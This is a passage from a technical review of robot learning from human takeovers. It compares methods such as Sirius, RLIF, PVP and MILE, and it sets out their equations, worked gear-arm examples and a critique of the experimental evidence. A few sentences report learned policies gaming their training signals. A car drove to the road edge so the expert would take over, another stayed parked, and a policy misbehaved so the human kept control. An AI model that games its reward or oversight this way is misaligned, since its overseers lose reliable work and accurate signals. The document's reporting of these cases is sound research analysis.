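| Demonstrations and corrections (HG-DAgger) | 75.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Robot steps added, no reweighting | 80.0 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Robot steps added, half corrections (IWR) | 87.3 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

Adding the robot's steps raised the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points on each data set, and reweighting added another 1 to 10. Standard deviations were as high as 8 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence individually, but all of them were improvements. On a coffee-making task with three operators, IWR reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. That comparison didn't test the robot's steps without reweighting, so it can't show how much each contributed.

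Liu and colleagues varied the share of corrections in training from its natural level up to the point where no robot steps remained. Performance peaked at a share of one half and fell on either side. They attribute the drop at higher shares to a loss of diversity. But at the highest share, only corrections and demonstrations remain, so the drop could come from too much weight on corrections as well as from the missing robot steps. In a separate test, treating the steps just before a takeover as ordinary robot data lowered performance on both simulated tasks.

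*Pixel-UMI* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It started with a policy that averaged 6.8% task progress at folding a box and hanging up a jacket. After two rounds of correction, training on complete runs raised this to 79.8%, compared with 69.8% for training on the interventions alone. The complete runs included the mistakes that had prompted the takeovers, so copying the rest of the robot's behavior must have helped more than copying those mistakes hurt. The gap grew from 3.4 points after the first round to 10 after the second, perhaps because a better policy produces better data to copy.

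Sometimes the robot's own steps help, whatever their quality, because they show ordinary work in the same setting as the corrections. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) recorded demonstrations of box folding inside a cage and ran the later correction rounds without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because it could exploit the difference in background. Presumably it learned to make recovery motions when it saw no cage. The paper recorded each run in full, and about 30% of the first round was human intervention, so the recordings also included ordinary work without the cage.

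Liu and colleagues capped Sirius's memory at 500 runs and compared rules for deciding which to discard. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked best. On a nut-assembly task that had accumulated more than 3,000 runs, this rule matched or beat keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding the runs with the most interventions, on the theory that the rest showed the best behavior, did worse. The data still included the robot's own steps between interventions, so the result doesn't show that actions nobody corrected are useless. It suggests that after the first few hundred runs without a takeover, more of them add very little.

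### Copying mediocre habits

Fitting a policy to its own actions cannot improve it. Suppose that in some state the gear arm takes a slow detour 70 times in 100 and the direct path 30 times. A policy trained on all 100 actions will learn to take the detour 70% of the time. Sirius changes the proportions by removing the actions that came just before takeovers. If the operator interrupts a share $p$ of the detours, and training uses only the newest robot steps and fits them exactly, then

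$$\text{new odds of a detour}=(1-p)\times\text{old odds}.$$

With $p=0.2$, 56 detours remain against 30 direct paths, so the share of detours falls to 65%. With $p=0$, it stays at 70% however many rounds are run. An operator who catches a detour only one time in five slowly discourages it here, whereas EIL would come to accept it. IWR removes no data, so it relies on the corrections to outweigh the detours.

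There is evidence that such copying hurts performance. Ordinary behavior cloning did poorly when trained on data collected with Sirius, and Liu and colleagues blame the suboptimal behavior in that data. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize giving all the data equal weight in retraining for the same reason, and note that even successful runs contain hesitations and detours.

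One response is to filter more strictly. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a version of aggregation that keeps only the correction, as a separate episode, on the grounds that the actions leading to a failure should not count as expert supervision. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a little more. When a run contains interventions, it discards everything before the last takeover, because several changes of control in one run tend to give the policy conflicting examples. The only robot actions it keeps from such a run are those after the final correction.

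Han and colleagues also kept Sirius's rule that corrections should make up half the training distribution. They applied it to a robot hand controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns images and instructions into motion. After three rounds, their system pulled a tissue from a pack in 19 of 20 trials and lifted a plush toy in 13 of 20. Online training without the weights succeeded in 16 and 4 trials, and training on the same number of ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 15 and 7. For the toy, unweighted data from supervised runs therefore helped less than ordinary demonstrations. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gap of 13 to 4 between weighted and unweighted training is unlikely to be due to chance.

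Li and colleagues keep all the data but weight each one-second burst of motion by how much closer it brought the task to completion. Their software links similar-looking moments across all the recorded runs, then searches backward from the successful endings to estimate how many steps remain at each moment. The more a burst reduces the remaining steps, the larger its weight. A burst that makes no progress, or slips back too far along the way, gets zero weight. A slow detour can therefore drop out of training even though the operator let it continue.

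The weights don't depend on when the operator took over, so they are a useful check on the pre-takeover window. On one assembly task, robot segments just before an intervention received 0.42 times the weight of normal segments. So operators did tend to take over after unproductive motion, but zeroing the whole window, as Sirius does, probably discards some useful steps. The method reached 91% success after a few rounds and finished ahead of equal-weight retraining on all four tasks. But its measure of progress leaves out force and collision risk, so a segment that presses a gear on too hard would still get full weight.

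Other recent systems weight the robot's steps by the outcome of the attempt. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) gives failed runs zero weight. Amin and colleagues score autonomous actions with a learned value function but mark every human correction as good.

### Imitation when nobody has to watch

Sirius needed an operator who watched constantly, and its successors were designed to remove that burden. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor to predict trouble a few steps ahead and call the operator only when it does. They used the steps before past takeovers, which Sirius had discarded, as the monitor's examples of failure. The robot still retrained on every stored step, including those that no human had been asked to watch.

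Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended the approach to a single policy for many tasks. Operators supervised the robots throughout the first round and only on request in the next two. Unaided success rose by 13% across 12 simulated tasks and by 45% across 10 real ones. The researchers did not test how much of the gain came from copying the robot's own actions.

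Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, likewise add whole episodes to the original demonstrations, but they use a failure detector instead of constant supervision. Their system raised success by 25.9% on average over three rounds, more than four times the gain from Sirius, which hardly helped at hanging a mug or folding a towel. They attribute the difference to accidents that an operator can't easily undo, such as a mug falling on its side. Their robot rewinds to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, and the gains were noticeably smaller without rewinding. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether imitating the robot's steps is a good idea.

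The failure detector changes what a run without intervention means, since people may have left the robot alone only because the detector raised no alarm. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the mug task, it raised no alarm in 22% of the runs that failed.

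## Takeovers as penalties and everything else as neutral

Sirius and similar methods need behavior worth copying, from either the operator or the robot. Another group of methods trains the robot only to avoid takeovers. The robot receives a penalty for each takeover and a reward of zero for every other step, and it learns by trial and error which behavior doesn't prompt the operator to take over. In its purest form, this approach needs no reward function for the task, and the operator's corrections don't have to be skillful.

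*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used an early version of this approach as a safety measure. A person watched a program learn three Atari games for about 4.5 hours each. When the program chose an action the person considered catastrophic, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the program received a negative reward. A classifier trained on these decisions then did the blocking. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. When the researchers kept the penalty but let the bad actions through, the program never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong it kept forgetting how bad they were.

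In those experiments, non-intervention meant only that the person did not consider the action catastrophic. The program still learned to play well from the game's score.

### How penalties spread backward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, dropped the task score altogether. (RLIF stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback.) The last transition before a takeover gets a reward of −1. All other transitions get 0, including the operator's own steps. The robot then looks for the policy with the highest discounted return,

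$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, shrinks penalties that lie further in the future.

Take one short attempt by the gear arm, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Step | Action | In control | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry the gear over the shaft | Robot | 0 | −0.73 |
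| 2 | Tilt the gear | Robot | 0 | −0.81 |
| 3 | Lower it | Robot | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4 | Jam it against the shaft | Robot | −1 | −1.00 |
| 5 | Lift it | Operator | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Straighten it | Operator | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Lower it | Robot | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Press it on | Robot | 0 | 0 |

On the next attempt, the arm keeps the gear upright at step 2 and finishes without a takeover, so every return is 0. Tilting the gear and keeping it upright both earned a reward of 0, but tilting it from the same state had a return of −0.81. Because no return can be higher than 0, a step that never leads to a takeover gets the best possible score, even though its reward was neutral.

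The second attempt also clears step 1 of blame. Luo and colleagues train with off-policy reinforcement learning, which can reuse data that the operator or an older policy produced. It updates each score using what the current policy would do next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Once the policy has learned to keep the gear upright, carrying it over the shaft leads to a score of 0. EIL with a four-step window would have labeled all four of the robot's steps before the takeover as bad. RLIF doesn't need a window, but it does need enough attempts to discover the harmless alternative.

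Missed mistakes also do less damage than they do in EIL. If the operator catches a mistake one time in five, and always immediately, its average reward is −0.2, which is still worse than the 0 for an action nobody interrupts. For a single choice like this, good actions score higher on average as long as mistakes lead to takeovers more often than good actions do. But a mistake that the operator never catches scores as well as a flawless action.

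### Judging well and acting badly

Luo and colleagues argue that for many problems a mistake is easier to detect than to correct well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. A car trained to avoid takeovers can instead learn to stay out of the situation. Similarly, the gear operator may free a jammed gear clumsily, but the arm doesn't have to copy the motion. A robot trained this way could become better at the task than its supervisor, whereas methods that imitate corrections offer no general way to do so.

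The argument replaces an assumption about the operator's skill with one about the operator's timing. RLIF assumes that the choice of when to take over tracks how poor the robot's action is. Luo and colleagues' simulated operator follows this rule:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_H(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

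The value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ represents the operator's judgment, and higher values are better. $\pi_H$ is the operator's own way of acting, and $\delta$ is the tolerance threshold. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the operator misses one poor action in 20 and interrupts one good action in 20. The model separates judgment from skill, so a simulated operator can recognize good walking without being able to walk. For comparison, another simulated operator took over at random.

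The researchers tested RLIF on a robot hand that turns a pen and on two simulated robots that walk or hop. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to expert performance. These are the results with the least skilled operator on each task:

| Task | Operator's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
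| Hopper | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF was on average two to three times better than the best DAgger variants. Their own averages over all skill levels give smaller ratios against the best variant on each task: 1.4 for the pen, 1.5 for the walker and 2.1 for the hopper. RLIF's advantage is much larger with poor operators and can disappear with good ones. On the walker, with an operator whose skill level was about 110, one DAgger variant scored 113 and RLIF scored 109.

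The setup also helped RLIF. Its value-based operator judged actions with a strong value function, whereas the DAgger operators took over at random or when the robot's action differed too much from their own. The researchers had put 10 to 50 expert demonstrations into the robot's memory, all with a reward of zero, which RLIF treats the same as perfect work. The DAgger variants started from the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations don't explain the gap between the methods, but they may help explain how RLIF reached 75 on the hopper when the takeovers were random.

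Another test varied the operator's judgment while keeping the corrections equally unskilled. With the walker operator at level 20, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 when the value function came from a mediocre expert's data, and to 34 when it came from a poor expert's. A robot trained with RLIF can exceed its operator's motor skill, but its performance depends heavily on how well the operator can tell good behavior from bad.

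### The conditions of the guarantee

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let $V^*$ be the best achievable return on the real task, $V^{\text{ref}}$ the return of the policy that represents the operator's judgment, and $V^{H}$ the return of the operator's own policy. A policy that does best on the takeover penalties then satisfies

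$$V^*-V^{\text{RLIF}}\;\le\;\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{H}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the reference policy or the operator, whichever is more frequent. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only $V^*-V^H$ in place of the minimum. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the reference policy 95 and the operator 90, and the last term is 6. RLIF is then guaranteed to earn at least 89 and DAgger at least 84. These are worst cases, and RLIF's is just below the operator's 90.

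The theorem requires $\beta > 0.5$, so poor actions must provoke takeovers more often than good ones. It also assumes that the operator's own policy would pass the test for non-intervention, which is harder to reconcile with the argument about clumsy operators. In the proof, the operator takes over when the value of the robot's action is more than $\delta$ below that of the reference policy's action. An unskilled operator's actions would often fail that test. The guarantee therefore suits operators who act nearly as well as they judge, or who tolerate much worse actions before taking over. The simulated operators at levels 10 to 20 presumably fall outside it, so the evidence that a robot can far surpass its operator comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

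### Penalties from real operators

On a real robot arm, a person took over with a 3D mouse whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly. In one task, the arm used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. In the other task, it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. Both policies started from five imperfect demonstrations. Attempts lasted at most 5 seconds, or 50 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, a penalty at the end still counts for 61% of its size at the first step, so it mattered little if the operator reacted a few steps late. A delay would matter more in a long task.

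People's timing varies considerably. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty of −1 but add a reward of 10 for completing the task. Their software also learns the whole range of returns an action might bring, not just the average, and favors actions whose worst outcomes are least bad. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

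*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last one, because it is less certain that earlier steps were responsible. It also adds a task reward and penalizes only the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that the penalties from a bad run don't outweigh the reward for success.

In a test with more people, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four participants supervise two simulated arm tasks, and RLIF learned neither within the allotted steps. This fits their earlier finding that people respond more to stalled progress than to the quality of the current action, though the step limit may also have been too low for a method that learns from so sparse a signal. When they ranked six learning methods by final success, a simulated operator who responds to stalled progress produced exactly the same ranking as real people. An operator who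 responds to poor individual actions, as in Luo and colleagues' model, predicted results with people less reliably, so RLIF's simulated results may overstate how well it works with people.

Penalizing takeovers does nothing to reduce the work of watching for them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that methods of this kind generally leave the monitoring and timing to the operator, and it trains a software agent to handle them, with a human as backup. (LaND, an earlier navigation system, learned to predict where a person would halt the robot and to avoid those places.)

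### Robots that seek help

Two earlier driving methods penalized takeovers while also learning from the corrections, and their experiments show why the penalty is needed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (EGPO), used an automated expert that took over whenever the car chose an action the expert itself was too unlikely to take. Training maximized an ordinary driving reward while keeping takeovers below a set limit. The car reached its destination in 85% of test runs. Without the limit it never did, because it had learned to head for the edge of the road and let the expert drive. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (HACO), replaced the automated expert with a person and removed the driving reward. HACO penalizes only the first step of a takeover, and the penalty grows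 with the difference between the car's action and the human's, starting near zero when they steer and brake alike. The car succeeded in 83% of test runs after about 50 minutes of training. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, it learned to stay parked at the start. The researchers suspect that late takeovers had penalized actions that were already correct. They ran that comparison only once, but RLIF also uses a flat penalty and could have the same problem.

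### Labeling values instead of rewards

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (PVP), also do without a task reward, but they make much more use of what the operator does. During a takeover, the software records both the human's action $a_H$ and the action $a_R$ that the robot would have taken. Training pushes the score of the human's action toward +1 and the score of the overridden action toward −1:

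$$\big(Q(s,a_H)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_R)+1\big)^2.$$

Unchallenged steps have no label. They get their scores through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the score of one step to agree with the score of the next:

$$\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2.$$

These numbers are labels for the action-value function, not rewards. Peng and colleagues considered giving human actions a reward of +1 and overridden actions a reward of −1, but the robot never carries out an overridden action, so nobody knows which state would have followed. With only the +1 reward left, the policy learned to misbehave so that the human would keep control. Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, does reward the operator's steps, but it also keeps a separate value function that excludes this bonus. It uses only that function to update earlier steps, so the bonus cannot raise the value of the mistake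 that prompted the takeover.

PVP and RLIF can give opposite scores to the same action. In the gear example, RLIF gives the jam at step 4 a score of −1. PVP bases the jam's score on the best action available at step 5, the operator's lift, which scores near +1, so the jam gets about +0.9. Only the action that the robot proposed at step 5, perhaps pushing harder, gets −1. PVP therefore teaches the arm what to do once the gear has jammed, but its equations don't directly discourage jamming it. They could even favor a route that ends in human help over one that needs none. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by advising operators to drive the first one or two runs themselves, which gives ordinary driving high scores too.

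In a simulated driving test with keyboard control, PVP trained for 40,000 steps, of which a person controlled about 14,600. The trained car completed 86% of its test runs, compared with 47% for IWR, 14% for HACO and 5% for HG-DAgger. HACO had reached 83% in its own tests, which used a steering wheel, and this may explain part of the drop. A standard reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward reached 70% after a million steps.

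The unchallenged steps contributed a great deal. Without temporal-difference learning, PVP's success rate fell to 22%. In another driving simulator, leaving out data from the robot's autonomous driving cut success from 73% to 33%. Peng and colleagues say those steps align with human preferences because nobody intervened, but the training equations don't include that judgment. An unchallenged step can receive a high or a low score, depending on where it leads.

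PVP trains the agent to act like the operator, so it depends on the skilled corrections that RLIF tries to do without. Peng and colleagues assume an attentive operator who always demonstrates desirable actions, and say the method does not apply to tasks people cannot demonstrate. In the keyboard test, the human drivers completed 97% of their runs, 11 percentage points more than the car they trained.

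## Reading non-intervention through a model of the operator

EIL, Sirius and RLIF each fix in advance how training uses a step without a takeover. Other researchers hold that the meaning of such a step depends on the operator. If a strict, attentive operator does nothing, the robot is probably working well, but a distracted or lenient operator may do nothing even when it isn't. On this view, an engineer needs a model of when the operator takes over before inferring anything from the times they don't.

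The inference follows from Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the chance that a stretch contains a fault before anyone looks at the log, $d$ the detection probability, and $f$ the chance that the operator interrupts a good stretch. Then

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{no takeover})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose again that one stretch in ten contains a fault and that the operator never takes over needlessly. If the operator detects a fault with probability 0.9, the chance that a quiet stretch contains one is $0.01/0.91$, or about 1.1%. With a detection probability of 0.4, the chance is $0.06/0.96$, or 6.25%, even though the quiet stretch looks the same in the log.

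Needless takeovers also weaken the evidence. If the operator interrupts good stretches as often as faulty ones, the estimate stays at 10%. If they interrupted good stretches more often than faulty ones, non-intervention would be evidence of a fault. That would be odd for someone supervising a robot arm, but people who teach with praise often do something similar.

### Teachers whose silence means "wrong"

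In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had people train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield by rewarding or punishing its moves. Of the 227 participants they classified, 125 usually rewarded correct moves and gave no feedback on wrong ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, and only 6 mainly punished mistakes. For the largest group, silence after a move was therefore evidence that the move was wrong.

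The learning program I-SABL estimated each trainer's habits while learning the task. In situations where explicit feedback had already revealed the right move, it checked how often the trainer had stayed silent after right and wrong moves. In a study with people from dog-training forums, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions. A version that assumed trainers nearly always respond did so in 23%.

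A robot operator who can only take over or stay out cannot praise the robot, so the punishing pattern is nearly the only one available. This makes it more reasonable to count non-intervention in the robot's favor, but it doesn't establish how much weight non-intervention should get.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to teach by judging moves in recorded games of Pac-Man. The teachers were silent about 30% of the time. Counting silence as approval improved learning, even when the researchers had told the teachers that silence would count as criticism. But the recorded moves were better than random, and approving all of them worked better than criticizing all of them. Some of the benefit therefore came from the high share of good moves, not from what the teachers meant.

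Telling teachers that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful. On one board, the learner's average score was 371 with that instruction, 413 with open-ended instructions, and 354 with no teacher. An engineer who tells operators how their inaction will be interpreted can't assume they will adapt well.

### Inaction as a choice

A more general approach is to treat whatever a person does as a choice among options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to a robot with an off switch. The person can press the switch, and the robot then stays where it is, or do nothing, and the robot finishes its planned motion. If $R_{\text{go}}$ and $R_{\text{stop}}$ are the total rewards of those two outcomes, then

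$$P(\text{do nothing})=\frac{e^{\beta R_{\text{go}}}}{e^{\beta R_{\text{go}}}+e^{\beta R_{\text{stop}}}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose finishing the motion is either 2 units better than stopping or 2 units worse. With $\beta=1$, the person does nothing in 88% of the good cases and 12% of the bad ones, so inaction favors the good case by about 7 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$ the figures are 55% and 45%, and inaction says almost nothing. At the other extreme, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyzes a perfectly rational person, who lets the robot act only if the action is worth more than switching it off.

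Even that person's inaction shows only that continuing was better than stopping. A gear arm that slowly scrapes its way to a finished job would meet that standard. Jeon and colleagues also warn that an engineer who guesses the person's options wrongly may get a worse estimate of what that person wants. If the operator is looking at a phone, a model that assumes they are choosing between taking over and doing nothing will mistake their inaction for approval.

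### MILE's model of a takeover

Korkmaz and Bıyık built the most developed version of this idea for robots that learn from takeovers. In MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), the operator has to decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action. The operator compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and takes over if correcting the difference is worth the effort.

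Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of an action, with higher values better. The operator tends to choose good actions but not always the best one, so that $\pi_H(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the operator's mental model, meaning the probabilities they assign to the robot's possible next actions. If the operator would choose action $a$, they take over with probability

$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big).$$

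Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so this is a probit model. $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. The constant $c$ represents the effort of taking over. The operator is more likely to step in when the robot seems about to do something much worse than they would, and less likely when taking over requires more effort.

The robot doesn't know $Q$. However, because $\pi_H$ is proportional to $e^Q$, the difference between the logarithms of two action probabilities equals the difference between their values. Substituting this and averaging over the operator's possible choices gives

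$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_H}\Big[\Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[\ln\pi_H(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_H(a'\mid s)\big]-c\Big)\Big],$$

which depends only on action probabilities, and a neural network can learn those.

Suppose the gear arm is holding a tilted gear above the shaft. The operator would straighten the gear with probability 0.9 and push it with probability 0.1, a difference of 2.20 in log probability. They expect the robot to push with probability 0.8, and $c=1$. If they would straighten the gear, the expected gap is $0.8\times2.20=1.76$, and they take over with probability $\Phi(0.76)=0.78$. If they would push it themselves, the gap is $-0.44$, and the probability is $\Phi(-1.44)=0.07$. The total is $0.9\times0.78+0.1\times0.07$, or about 0.71. Changing the effort cost or the operator's expectation changes the result considerably:

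| Probability the operator gives to a push | Effort cost $c$ | Takeover probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.005 |

With the lower effort cost, non-intervention multiplies the odds that the operator expected a push by $0.29/0.74$, or about 0.4. With the higher effort cost, it multiplies them by about 0.9, so it is almost uninformative. In both cases, it is evidence about what the operator *expected*. If the operator wrongly believed that the arm was about to straighten the gear, their inaction reflects that belief and is not evidence in favor of the push that followed.

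### Training the policy and the mental model together

MILE trains two networks, one for the policy and one for the operator's mental model. $\pi_H$ is also unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık substitute the policy being trained, reasoning that the robot should end up acting as the operator would. The loss has two equally weighted parts. One penalizes wrong predictions of whether the operator takes over at each step, and adjusts both networks. The other applies only during takeovers and trains the policy to give high probability to the operator's actions.

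Non-intervention affects training through the first part. If the model gives probability $P$ to a takeover and none happens, the loss for that step is $-\ln(1-P)$, which is about 1.2 in the first row of the table and 0.3 in the second. Training can reduce this loss by making the policy favor the push, which treats the operator's inaction as approval of what they expected. It can also change the mental model, which implies that the operator expected something better. A single step without a takeover isn't enough to tell which is right. In the real-robot experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık restricted the choice somewhat by starting the mental model from the three example runs they had shown the operator. The finished robot uses only the policy.

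They tested MILE on a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole with very little clearance. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. One person then supervised three runs in each of four rounds. After these 12 runs, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods they compared it with struggled to improve.

Those methods normally train on demonstrations too, but here they had only the supervised runs. In a simulated drawer-opening task, adding demonstrations made them competitive with MILE, though they leveled off at around the skill of the expert who intervened. The simulated operators also used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, which gave it an advantage it would not have with people. The simulations therefore show that the method works when its model of the operator is right.

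The ten-person study is a better check on the model itself. Participants aged 20 to 28 supervised the same block task, with no instructions about how often to intervene, and controlled the robot about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than both a rule that always predicts no takeover and a neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. Most participants rated MILE's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. The test is narrow, with ten young adults and one task, but most methods in this area have had less testing.

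It doesn't confirm that operators reason as the formula describes, though. Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, and also set a scale $\sigma$ that divides everything inside $\Phi$. For the real arm they used $c=70$ and $\sigma=100$. With those settings, an operator who expects the robot to act exactly as well as they would still takes over with probability $\Phi(-0.7)$, or 24%. The constant $c$ is hard to interpret as a measure of effort, and it mostly seems to adjust the formula to the scale of each policy's probabilities.

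Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two other limits. The model predicts a takeover from the current state alone, but people may watch a mistake develop and wait to see whether the robot recovers. (In practice, Korkmaz and Bıyık also gave the networks the three previous time steps.) The model also assumes that the operator's expectations are accurate, which is least likely just after retraining, when the operator has seen the old policy but not the new one.

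### What people respond to

The human data Teegavarapu and colleagues collected for Q-OIL is directly relevant to the first limit, because their eight participants responded more to stalled progress than to the quality of the robot's current action. All eight were familiar with controlling robots remotely, and over 24 runs they controlled the arm for roughly 40,000 of about 200,000 steps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress with their reference value function $V^*$, which is higher in states closer to success. Their progress-based model uses the gain over the last $k$ steps, $\Delta_k=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$. If $\Delta_k$ is smaller than $\delta$, the least progress the operator tolerates, the operator takes over with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise with probability $\beta$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the off-switch example.) They tried values of $k$ up to 32 and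 chose the $k$ and $\delta$ that best predicted human takeovers. They used one setting for every participant and task, so the model describes an average operator rather than a strict or lenient one.

Their results on held-out data also make it possible to calculate how much one quiet step reveals. People intervened in about 8.4% of those steps. Combining this with the reported accuracy of two rules gives the following estimates:

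| Condition | Share of all steps | Takeover rate when present | Takeover rate when absent | Share of quiet steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 29% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 26% |
| Current action is poor | 33% | 11.4% | 6.9% | 32% |

Learning that nobody intervened at a given step lowers the chance that progress had stalled only slightly, from 29% to 26%, and hardly changes the chance that the current action was poor. A long stretch without intervention should provide more evidence than a single step, but neighboring steps are so alike that engineers can't multiply the effects as if the operator judged each step independently.

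A larger study found partly different results about what people respond to. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analyzed 7,435 episodes in which 120 people watched a real robot arm place shapes into holes and pushed it when they thought it needed correcting. A model with seven features of the motion, including its direction and efficiency, predicted the corrections better than a model with efficiency alone. Removing the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to distance than to cues that the robot is moving as expected.

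The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Distance to the goal at one moment is a different measure from progress over the last several moments. The arm also followed smooth paths that the researchers had planned in advance, so it probably rarely stalled, and it often failed by heading for the wrong place. People may well watch for stalling when a robot fails by getting stuck, and watch its direction when it fails by going the wrong way. If so, a takeover model fitted to one kind of failure could predict takeovers poorly for another.

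Wang and colleagues also conclude that takeovers depend on the robot's recent history. Their comparison doesn't test this directly, because both models had access to the history.

Operators' standards can also change with the robot's record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, assigned 60 people to supervise a robot that planned to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its trials. People corrected the more competent robot earlier. When the robots took the most direct path, people corrected the more competent one with about 14% of the path left and the less competent one with 5% left. They also left more of the less competent robot's failures uncorrected. The researchers suspect that people expect more of a capable robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Zhu and colleagues predicted the reverse, that operators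 would become more patient as policies improve. Either way, using a model with a constant effort penalty will lead to misreading the log as the robot gets better.

### Operator models as test equipment

A model of the operator is also useful for testing learning methods without people. This is the main use to which Teegavarapu and colleagues put theirs. They compared the ranking of six methods under human supervision with the rankings under simulated operators, using Spearman's correlation,

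$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. For the progress-based operator, whose ranking matched the human one exactly, $\rho=1$.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But swapping two neighboring methods would lower $\rho$ only to 0.94, and a human ranking based on four people could easily have two close methods in the wrong order. The stronger result is that the choice of simulated operator changed which methods looked good. HG-DAgger did relatively well with an operator who responded to poor individual actions, while a reinforcement learning method that simply stores corrections in the robot's memory did better when takeovers were random. Researchers who test on one simulated operator may therefore pick the method that suits their assumptions.

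### A bonus for corrections

Q-OIL, the learning method in the same paper, gives quiet steps the ordinary task reward (1 for success, 0 otherwise) instead of interpreting them with the progress model. It adds a bonus $b$ to steps where the operator is in control, which encourages the robot to explore near the corrections without requiring it to copy them closely.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had reason to be cautious about copying intervention actions. According to their reference value function, an action taken during an intervention led to a path about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for one in an ordinary demonstration. In 30% of intervention segments, the robot ended up further from success than it started.

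To keep the bonus from rewarding the mistakes that lead to corrections, Q-OIL trains its two value functions toward different targets:

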